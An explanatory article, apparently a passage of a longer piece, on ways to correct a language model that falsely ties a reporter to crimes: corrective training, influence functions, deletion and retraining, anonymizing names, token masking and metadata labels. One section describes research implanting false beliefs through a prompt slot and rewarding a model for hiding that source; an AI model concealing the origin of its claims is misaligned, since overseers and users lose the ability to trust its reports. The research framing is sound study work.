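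It is unclear how much of this damage true documents would cause. Nutter and colleagues suspect that training on documents interferes with what the model learned in post-training. When they added the same kind of documents before post-training, reality drift almost disappeared, so the timing seems to matter a great deal. If they are right, accurate articles about Marrick could also do harm. Another LessWrong post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, reports that after training on false facts, the model's hidden states separated true statements from false ones less cleanly than after training on neutral text. This suggests that falsehood itself does some harm. Marrick's correction would avoid that effect if the documents contained nothing invented.

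### Corrections in the prompt

Each new correction by this method needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model once so that it would believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the slot, and tested the model on facts that were not in the training documents.

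An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The training and test facts came from the same generator, which helped raise these rates. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts.

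When a user insisted twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact, this model still held to it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Training a separate model on documents about each fact achieved a higher rate, but it did more damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the original model scored 0.94, this model 0.84, and the single-fact models 0.62.

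A company could use such a slot to hold thousands of short corrections, adding Marrick's whenever her name came up. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts but usually cited the prompt. That wouldn't matter much here, since "according to the information provided, she has no convictions" is a good answer. But the false association would remain in the weights, and anyone able to write in the slot could add a new false association. Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for deployed models.

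To stop the model from citing the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning in which a second model rewarded the first for acting on the fact without mentioning the slot. This raised the belief rate, but the reward was for nearly the same behavior that the rate measures. As they acknowledge, the model may have learned to avoid mentioning the slot while believing the facts no more than before.

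They therefore looked for a sign of belief that the reward did not directly target. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into words. For each layer *l*, it uses a matrix J that approximates how a small change in that layer's hidden state, h, would change the final one:

J ≈ ∂h(final) / ∂h(*l*)

Multiplying h by J estimates what the middle state contributes to the final state. The model's last step then converts the result into a ranking of possible next tokens. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after reading a false fact in the slot and 0.007 just after a true one. After the document training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer detected a difference.

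This is encouraging, but the training also made the lens less responsive in general. For false statements in the system prompt but outside the slot, the count of falsity words fell from 1.74 to about 0.3. The model may have become less likely to notice falsehoods in its prompt, which would not mean that it believes the facts in the slot. Before the reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which facts would survive pushback (a correlation of 0.03). Afterwards the correlation was −0.37, meaning that the model more often gave up facts with higher counts.

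The same problem would arise if a company kept adjusting the correction about Marrick until the model passed a fixed list of questions about her. Passing would be weak evidence that the model's belief had changed, and the company would need to test the model on questions not used for tuning.

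## Finding the source documents and retraining without them

Editing a model or training it on extra documents leaves Tilda Marrick's 300 trial reports in the corpus. To delete them, a developer first has to find them, and OpenAI could not find the source documents for Max Schrems's wrong date of birth. The developer then has to retrain the model, which is by far the most expensive step in any of the remedies.

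### Searching by name and by wording

The simplest method is to search the corpus for a name. "Tilda Marrick" is rare, so one pass would find all 330 pages except any that misspell it. Search engines often use BM25, a formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Neither method uses the model, so neither can show which pages affected its answer.

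Many of the documents that such searches find don't state the fact in question. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, matched training documents to factual questions and had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matches. Depending on the questions and the search method, between 9.8% and 61.3% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while 39.8 to 91.8% were at least on the same topic. BM25 did better than a search that compared neural-network representations of the texts. (GPT-5's judgments agreed only moderately with a human's.)

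No page states that Marrick committed a crime, so a search for pages that do would find nothing to delete.

### The influence formula

The direct way to learn whether a document affected an answer is to retrain the model without it. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) explains that testing a single training example this way takes two full training runs that are identical except for one row in one batch. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a method from statistics.

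The estimate needs a few symbols:

- z is a training document, and q is a question together with the answer under investigation, such as "Did a court ever convict Tilda Marrick? Yes."
- n is the number of training documents.
- θ stands for all the model's weights, and θ∗ for their values after training.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, a number that is larger the less probable the model finds the text z. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss.
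- ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which gives its rate of change for each weight.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

At the minimum, the gradients of all the training documents add up to zero. Removing z upsets this balance, and the weights have to shift by some amount Δ to restore it:

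H Δ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z, θ∗)

Multiplying by the inverse of H gives the shift, Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ∗). The loss on the question then changes by roughly the product of its own gradient and this shift. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so the influence score leaves it out:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ∗)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ∗)

A document with a large positive score supports the answer, meaning that removing the document should raise the loss on the answer and make the answer less probable.

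This derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models rarely reach one. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so every practical method approximates it.

The formula also scores documents one at a time, which is a more serious weakness for Marrick. If 300 reports all contribute to the same mistake, removing any one of them leaves 299, and the answer hardly changes. Each report might therefore have a low score even though removing all of them would fix the error.

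### Why a high score need not mean that the document states the fact

Suppose a model has two weights. Raising the first makes "fraud" more probable after Marrick's name, and raising the second makes it more probable everywhere. Suppose also that raising either weight makes the false answer more probable, in the proportions (3, 2), and that H is the identity matrix. A blog post that mentions Marrick beside the fraud trial pushes the weights by (1, 0), so its score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3. A glossary of financial crime that never mentions her but repeats "fraud" many times pushes them by (0, 2), so its score is 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4.

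The glossary ranks first, and its score is correct because removing it would make the false answer less probable, but deleting it would be a serious mistake.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same divergence in a real model. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text, then searched all the passages for the sources of about 5,400 facts. BM25 placed a passage that stated the fact in its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, while their influence method, TrackStar, did so for 51.5%.

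They then gave the finished model one more training step on each top-ranked passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's raised it by 0.83%. This test somewhat favors TrackStar because it selects passages using the same kind of gradient that drives the extra step. The test also measures the effect of adding a passage, and deleting one may not have the opposite effect. Still, in a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar selected.

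Some of the high-scoring passages supported the answer indirectly. When the question was about one man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Others matched only part of a name. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Some only repeated the answer. The model wrongly classified the word "Présent" as English, and one of the top passages consisted of the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over, with other languages mixed in. A few had no apparent connection with the question.

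This kind of partial match could affect Marrick. If a man named Dean Marrick was once convicted of fraud, news about him might contribute to the false answer about her. A search for her full name would miss that news, and deleting it would also remove a true fact about him.

Chang and colleagues also searched for the sources of the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. They found passages stating the wrong answer in 28.5% of cases, but many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the answer key had "comedian". Partial matches were much more common. So there is usually no single false page that a company could remove to correct an error.

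### Tests in which the researchers knew the cause

Researchers can judge an influence method fairly only in cases where they already know which documents caused an answer. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases by training pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus with the relevant sentences removed. For each fact, they removed every sentence that named both the subject and the object. They also removed sentences that named only one of them, unless that name was very common.

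This removal had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, on 3,221 facts with enough coverage in Wikipedia, and by 3.7 points, from 18.8%, on a second corpus. In some cases the removal helped, apparently by eliminating a competing answer. For example, the model could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once the sentences about Warsaw as a capital were gone.

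Only 261 of the Wikipedia facts met the criterion that the full model had learned the fact and the filtered model had not. For these, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences named both the subject and the object, compared with at most 35% on the other corpus. This scoring is strict, because sentences naming only one of the two may also have helped the model learn the fact. With one of the better influence methods, 66% of the top Wikipedia sentences named only one, and 19% named both.

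About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to a standard adjustment that stops documents with large gradients from dominating the ranking. The adjustment also increases the weight of a single name in a very short text, such as a byline on its own line. If an influence search ranked Marrick's bylines highly, their shortness might be part of the reason.

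Influence scores did better on grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked results contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, compared with 100% for BM25.

Source documents are also harder to find when many of them teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied how many documents taught each one. An influence method called EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but only 45% when each had 50. For another method, TRAK, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25 still performed well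 because each function had a unique name.

Marrick's case involves both a rare name and 300 similar documents, so a plain text search is probably the better tool for finding her pages.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods add up evidence within a document. The few tokens that carry the fact get lost among hundreds of others, and the usual loss makes this worse. For a token to which the model already gives probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Compared with the log-odds loss, −log(p / (1 − p)), its gradient is smaller by a factor of 1 − p:

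∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

If the model has learned to predict the crucial word with 99% probability, that word has only a hundredth of the weight it would have under the log-odds loss. Switching to log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised one simple method's recall from 1% to 100%. Across several methods, the gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points. The log-odds loss also helped on an existing benchmark that checks scores by retraining, so part of the weakness seems fixable. Whether these changes work on a full pretraining corpus is an open question.

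### Retraining OLMo on an altered stretch of text

Nadkarni and colleagues tested deletion directly on the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model. Its developers publish the training text, the order in which it was used, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

They first found facts that a model began answering correctly at a particular checkpoint and kept answering correctly at later ones. The questions were multiple choice, such as which city is the capital of France. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, replaced the relevant documents in the training text between the two checkpoints with unrelated documents of the same length, and repeated that stretch of training. The baseline was a guesser that always chose the most common answer for the type of question.

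Replacing the documents that named both the subject and the object (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in the stretch) lowered accuracy but left it 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline. Replacing every document that named either one (17.3% to 43.7% of the documents) kept the model from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on a control group of other facts barely changed in either case, so the replacements had not simply made the model worse.

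The first result is weaker evidence against narrow deletion than it looks, because Nadkarni and colleagues altered only one early stretch of training. The model had already seen the same names in previous batches and may have been close to learning the facts. Deleting those documents from the whole corpus would probably have had a larger effect. The model might also relearn the facts from later text, which this experiment could not show.

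A variation of the experiment replaced the documents with others that expressed the same type of relation for different names. This reduced accuracy about as much as unrelated replacements did, so documents about other capitals did not help the model learn a given capital. By the same reasoning, other reporters' bylines shouldn't be enough to teach a model that Marrick is a convict. The reverse experiment moved documents naming both the subject and the object into an earlier stretch of training. The model then learned more of the facts early, but never all of them.

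Many exam questions don't involve a pair of names. For three sets of these, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that ranked highest for each question, using either BM25 or the comparison of neural-network representations. (In a separate experiment on gender bias, they swapped pronouns and left the rest of the text alone.)

| Question set and model | Original text | Without top BM25 documents | Without top representation matches | Baseline |
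|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Accuracy on the original text is high because the researchers selected questions the model had just learned to answer. BM25 found more relevant documents, and deleting them caused the larger drop in accuracy every time, so a better search makes deletion more effective. But accuracy remained far above the baseline, and raising the number of deleted documents to 2,000 per question made little difference.

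### Removing facts from a Persian corpus

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, altered the text for a much longer stretch of training. They took an English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some English so that the model wouldn't forget what it knew. They tested it in Persian on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with five possible answers each. They chose wrong answers that were close to the right one. For a capital city, for instance, they included the country's largest other cities and the capitals of its neighbors.

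| Persian text used for training | Share of tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | Not applicable | 26.0% |
| Full text | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without randomly chosen other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |

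The English-only model's accuracy is the floor, a little above the 20% expected by chance. The last row controls for the amount of text. Oji and colleagues removed almost as much text as when they removed the subjects, but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an object, and accuracy did not fall. The losses in the other rows therefore come from the missing facts and have little to do with the smaller corpus.

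Removing the sentences that named both subject and object eliminated about a third of the model's gain from Persian text, measured from the floor. Removing every sentence that named the subject eliminated about two thirds. Oji and colleagues suspect that the narrower removal left documents in which one sentence names the person and the next gives the fact. This seems likely, since among facts the model didn't know in English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian after the narrower removal, compared with 24.4% after the wider one.

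Marrick's byline is on its own line, and the word "fraud" comes later, in the story. A rule that removed only sentences containing both would leave nearly all of her reports untouched.

After Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence about a subject, accuracy was still 6.4 points above the floor, most likely because facts carried over from English. In Persian, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the questions it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong. The gap was small for the original English-only model (27.5% and 24.1%). More carried over for subjects mentioned often in the English text. Accuracy was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and 46 to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Little would therefore carry over from another language about an obscure reporter, but a company deleting documents about a celebrity would have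 to search every language in the corpus.

When Oji and colleagues drew the wrong answers at random, the model that had never seen the subjects in Persian scored 42.4% instead of 32.4%. It could often guess from the name alone, for example by choosing an Iranian city for someone with a Persian name.

Deletion would leave Marrick in a similar position, because the model can still guess about an unfamiliar person. In their study of fictional surnames, Wang and colleagues proved that, within a simplified class of learning algorithms, any algorithm that generalizes well will pick up correlations of this kind.

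In one condition, Oji and colleagues replaced each sentence about a subject with a neutral one that would be true of any person, city or country. Accuracy was 4.4 points lower than when they simply removed the sentences. They suggest that the repeated neutral sentences gave the model a shallow picture of the subject that weakened what it knew from English. But this result is fragile, because replacement scored 2.9 points higher than removal when they phrased the test as questions and answers.

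### Evidence in documents that never state the fact

A model can learn something from text that never contains it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied this with 15 points of English grammar. One was the choice between "themselves" and "itself" when another noun stands between the subject and the verb. For each point, they set aside the training sentences that contained the construction, calculated influence scores for the rest, and called the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, the indirect evidence. For "themselves", this included simpler sentences such as "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

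They then removed these sentences and trained a new model from the same starting weights, with the remaining text in the same order. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points on the construction and 0.3 points on the others, so the sentences mattered mainly for that construction. Removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did less damage in every case.

Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the construction itself, for the five constructions that had enough of them. This reduced accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. The comparison is imperfect because many other examples remained in the corpus, but it suggests that a model may not depend most on the obvious documents.

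This is the best evidence that influence scores can identify real causes, and it doesn't conflict with the low recovery rates for facts that Sindlinger and colleagues reported. They counted how many top-scoring sentences contained the fact. Dai and colleagues instead removed the top-scoring sentences that did not contain the construction, and found that this still affected the model.

A model can learn how "themselves" works from thousands of unrelated sentences, but it can learn anything specific about Marrick only from text with her name in it. Other crime reports can teach it a general pattern, that a person named in a crime story is usually the defendant. That pattern may well be part of the reason for the mistake, but it is correct most of the time, and removing the evidence for it would mean removing crime reporting in general.

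A model can also work out a specific fact that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no statement gave the answer by itself. Without seeing the distances again, the model later named the right city (Paris, for example) 56% of the time on average across five such cities. It could also use the inference to answer other questions, such as which food people commonly eat there. It gave the right food a 57% probability when the alternatives were dishes from neighboring countries.

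The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. The training text also contained little besides the relevant clues, which in a real corpus would be scattered among billions of other documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to piece together anything much more complicated. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and both are far behind current models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions a related result, in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behavior even though no training text described it.

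A model's ability to combine clues makes it harder for a company to delete a dangerous or private fact, because the remaining clues all point to the truth. The same ability may help Marrick. Her conviction never happened, so the clues left after a deletion, such as a panel announcement or a colleague's thanks, mostly suggest that she is a reporter, and a model that combines them well should be more likely to describe her correctly.

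### How much to delete

In their experiments, Nadkarni and Oji each found that removing only the text in which two terms appear together is not enough, and that removing everything about the subject works much better. The wider deletion is impractical for famous subjects. Oji and colleagues had to leave five subjects out of their test set, including Iran, China and Microsoft, because the sentences that mentioned them made up about 6% of all the Persian text. It would be easy for Marrick, because her 330 pages would make up less than one in a million of the passages in the corpus that Chang and colleagues used.

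But most of these studies removed true facts and counted it as a success when the model stopped giving the right answer, whereas Marrick needs the model to start giving it. Deleting all 330 pages would also remove the 20 that describe her as a reporter, leaving the model to guess. It makes more sense to keep those 20 and delete only the 300 reports and the 10 other pages that mention her beside crimes. The experiments with true facts probably make this look harder than it is. A true fact has support throughout the corpus, so any documents the deletion misses help to restore it. Documents about Marrick that the deletion misses would mostly count against the false answer. None of these experiments tested that directly, and the model might still give the false answer because it tends to treat names in crime stories as defendants' names.

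How much other knowledge the model loses depends on the trial. Other newspapers will have covered the big trials, so the model can do without Marrick's reports on them. It may have little to lose on the smallest trials. Kandpal and colleagues found that models often miss facts that only a few documents mention, so the model probably never learned about a burglary that appeared in one local report, though newer models may remember more. The losses should be greatest for the trials in between, where Marrick wrote most of the coverage.

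These losses add up if a company does the same for everyone at risk. Deleting 300 reports for each of 1,000 court reporters would remove 300,000 articles and much of the corpus's local court coverage. Dai's results suggest that the model could then give worse answers even to court questions that the deleted articles didn't answer.

### What retraining costs

Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to train 270 models to check their influence scores. Each model had 67 million parameters, and a typical run took 23 hours on an Nvidia H100. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments would take 730 GPU-hours. These models are tiny, and the computing time needed rises quickly with size.

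A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. By this rule, one of Oji's Persian runs needed about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained, with two passes over 160 billion tokens, needed about 1.5 × 10²². A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10²⁴, or about 25,000 times as many as the Persian run. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, retraining that model would take roughly 4 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, correcting one answer about Marrick would cost more than $8 million, not counting post-training. The search can also require a lot of storage, since the influence index that Chang and colleagues built took up 87 terabytes.

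Starting from a saved checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, would hardly reduce the computation needed, because the new run has to begin before the first of the documents to be deleted. If 310 pages are scattered at random through the training text, the first appears, on average, after about 0.3% of the run.

A new run would also change answers that have nothing to do with Marrick. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated a stretch of training on identical data, which they attribute to small variations in how the GPUs share the work. They had to average several runs to separate the effect of the deletion from this noise. A company that trains a single replacement can't do that, so it should expect some unrelated answers to improve and others to get worse.

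In practice, no company would retrain a large model for one person. A company would instead add Marrick's reports to a list of exclusions and apply the list the next time it trained a model from scratch, which would add almost nothing to the cost of training. Until the new model was ready, the company would need an edit or a filter to stop the old one from repeating the accusation.

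## Changing names, sources and labels in the training text

An exclusion list keeps whole articles out of the next training run, although the only problem with Tilda Marrick's reports is her byline. Simon Thorne proposes a narrower change in Nieman Lab (2024). He argues that a permanent fix for the Bernklau error would remove Bernklau's name as the author of the articles, which would break the connection between the name and the crimes. He bases this on how language models learn and does not report a test.

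Nobody appears to have published a test since, which would involve training two models on the same news, one with bylines and one without, and asking both about the reporters. The available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments that changed pronouns, names, medical words or web addresses in training text, and most of them measured something other than a false accusation.

Thorne's article also describes a case that his proposal could not fix. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the foundation had sued Mark Walters, a radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Thorne suspects that the model linked Walters to the foundation because his show also promotes gun rights, in which case the error did not come from a byline.

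### Changing one word and keeping the document

The pronoun swap by Nadkarni and colleagues is the closest experiment to a byline test. They asked the model which of two people the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The sentences in each of the 783 pairs differ only in the pronoun's gender. The researchers selected the pairs where the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't.

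As in their work on facts, they then altered one stretch of OLMo 2's training text, this time choosing every document that mentioned one of these professions. They changed "he" to "she" in documents about mostly male professions and did the reverse for mostly female ones, using a grammar parser to determine whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". After they repeated that stretch of training with the altered text, the gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences was smaller in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter models. Bias fell more in the smaller model, which had more to begin with.

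This is encouraging for Thorne because the researchers changed the model's answers by changing pronouns without checking whom they referred to. A "he" in a document about a developer might have referred to the developer's brother. A byline is similar in that it appears in the same document as a crime story without referring to anyone in the story.

But swapping a pronoun adds evidence for the opposite conclusion, while removing a byline only takes evidence away. The equivalent of a pronoun swap would be to put another reporter's name on Marrick's articles, but the model might then associate that reporter with the fraud conviction.

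### Replacing every name

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed names on a much larger scale. They wanted a model that remembers few facts and relies on the documents it is given. Before training, they used software to find names of people, places, organizations and so on, and replaced each with a placeholder such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but got a new one in the next, so the model could follow a story without learning anything lasting about the people in it. They left dates, numbers and pronouns unchanged.

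They trained pairs of models that differed only in this replacement, then asked them factual questions without providing any reference text. The table shows the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 2.5 billion tokens of text.

| Names replaced in training | Questions answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Half of those detected | 20.9% |
| Three quarters of those detected | 9.0% |
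| All those detected | 2.9% |
| All those detected, but only in further training of an ordinary model | 28.5% |

Models trained on text with placeholders instead of names could still use information from a passage they were given. When the researchers supplied a relevant passage, the fully anonymized model averaged 48.1% on factual tasks, compared with 43.1% for the ordinary model. So removing names from text can preserve most of what it teaches about language and reasoning.

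The collapse in recall is less impressive than it looks, because the system normally replaces names in the questions too, and no model could answer a question about where PERSON74 was born. However, the paper lists the same 2.9% for questions that kept their real names, so replacing names in the questions can't fully explain the collapse.

The last row of the table matters most for a company that hopes to avoid full retraining. Training an ordinary model further on anonymized text removed only about a sixth of what it could recall. Training a finished model again on Marrick's reports without the bylines would probably also do little, because nothing in that text contradicts what the model already learned about her.

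Replacing only some of the names also reduced recall less than one might expect. When the software replaced half the names, the model retained 61% of its recall, although only a quarter of the sentences linking two names would have kept both if the software chose them at random. When it replaced three quarters, the model retained 26%, although only one such sentence in sixteen would have stayed intact. Facts appear in many sentences, and a few intact ones seem to preserve much of the recall. By the same logic, a filter that caught 225 of Marrick's 300 bylines could leave much more than a quarter of the false association.

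Cohen and colleagues read 50 documents and estimated that the name-finding software missed 10 to 13% of mentions. They weren't much concerned, because the missed names were more likely to be rare ones, which account for little of the knowledge in a model. But Marrick's name is rare, so the software is more likely to miss it. The software also treats "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as different people, and it would miss descriptions that identify someone without a name, such as "the Courier's crime correspondent".

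A company correcting only Marrick's case can avoid most of these problems by searching for her name. Protecting every court reporter, including those who have never complained, is harder because the company needs software that recognizes bylines. Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues (2024), in *Author Unknown*, tested five such packages and a model of their own on 754 news articles in ten languages. They scored how closely each tool's answer matched the author that a human reader had marked, with 1 for a perfect match. The best scores were 0.54 for German, 0.48 for English and 0.15 for Hindi.

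These scores measure overlapping letters, so they don't translate directly into a share of bylines found, but the researchers concluded that no package was consistently satisfactory. News sites mark authors in different ways and keep changing their page designs, and some put the name inside an image. A current language model would probably do much better than these packages, but running one over every news page in a corpus would cost far more.

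### Hiding a name from the training objective

A developer can also leave the byline in the file and change how the model trains on it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared several ways of doing this for medicine. They wanted a model that knew little about medicine but as much as possible about biology, and they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not. They then tried three treatments:

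- **Document filtering** drops every page that a second classifier judges to be medical.
- **Loss masking** lets the model read the medical tokens but never trains it to predict them.
- **Replacement** puts a blank marker in place of each medical token, and doesn't train the model to predict that either.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens preserved more of the models' ability in biology than dropping whole pages did. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token replacement predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than chance, and their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

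These results favor Thorne's remedy over deletion, since removing only the harmful words from a page worked better than removing the whole page. But medicine is a whole field with thousands of characteristic words, while a byline is two words, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how much a model would forget if only a byline were removed.

The difference between masking and replacement turns out to matter a great deal for bylines. Suppose the byline comes before the story. The training loss for the page is then the sum of a term for the byline and a term for the story:

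loss = −log p(byline) − log p(story | byline)

The story term trains the model to expect this story after this name, so it makes "fraud" more probable after "Tilda Marrick". Loss masking removes only the byline term and leaves

loss = −log p(story | byline)

The model would no longer learn to write her name at the top of a page, but it would keep learning that crime follows her name. Replacement changes the story term itself:

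loss = −log p(story | blank marker)

Her name is no longer involved. Rathi and Radford mention a related risk: a model can still form some internal representation of words that it reads but isn't trained to predict.

The answer changes if the newspaper prints the byline at the end. The loss is then −log p(story) − log p(byline | story), and the second term trains the model to produce Marrick's name after a story about fraud. This could make it name her when someone describes the crime and asks who did it. Masking the byline removes that term, provided nothing about the case follows her name. So a company that masks bylines has to know whether they come before or after the story, while replacing the name works in either position.

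### Marking the name as an author

A byline is also evidence that Marrick is a reporter, so making the 300 bylines clearer might be better than removing them. For example, each article could have "Author: Tilda Marrick, court reporter" above it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a label teaches a model the person's role, but several groups have put other kinds of labels on training documents.

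*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that places the source's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. As with a masked byline, the model reads the address but is not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model will also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

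The model used the addresses. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site before a set of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

The researchers concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents that belong together, rather than through their meaning. When they replaced every address with a meaningless string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", always using the same string for the same site, the average score was the same as with the real addresses.

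That is a reason to worry about adding an author label. The name "Tilda Marrick" above 300 crime stories already groups them, and that grouping caused the mistake. Adding the word "Author" might only make the group easier to recognize. But a fixed place for author names could also help a model distinguish the people who write articles from the people who appear in them. The experiment doesn't settle which effect would be larger, because it tested general ability and not what the model had learned about the people or organizations named in the labels.

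The benefit of web addresses is also less certain than MeCo's results suggested. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), a model trained with full addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when five worked examples came before each test question. Without examples, its average was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the ordinary model. Labels giving a page's quality or topic did not speed up training. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce MeCo's gain when they copied its schedule, though they used different data and tests, which may explain the disagreement.

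*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why short questions might not benefit. The researchers generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. They trained models on these strings, half of which had labels giving some or all of the five choices. They then gave the models the beginning of a new string, without labels, and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

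| Choices labeled in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 10 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 of 5 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 of 5 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest beginnings but recovered when given more symbols. In a further test, they could not identify the grammar after five symbols, while the model trained without labels often could. Apparently, when labels often supply the answer, training does less to teach a model to infer it from a few symbols.

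Artificial grammars are very different from newspaper articles, but the question "Who is Tilda Marrick?" is very short and has no label. A model could learn to use "court reporter" when it appears above an article and still fail to connect the role with her name elsewhere.

Labels can also go at the end of a document. According to Gao and colleagues, the source-aware training of Khalifa and colleagues (2024) adds an identifier after each document so that a model can trace what it knows to a source. An author label in that position would teach the model to go from an article to its writer. This is useful for giving credit, but an identifier does not describe a person's job, and the method was not designed to teach that.

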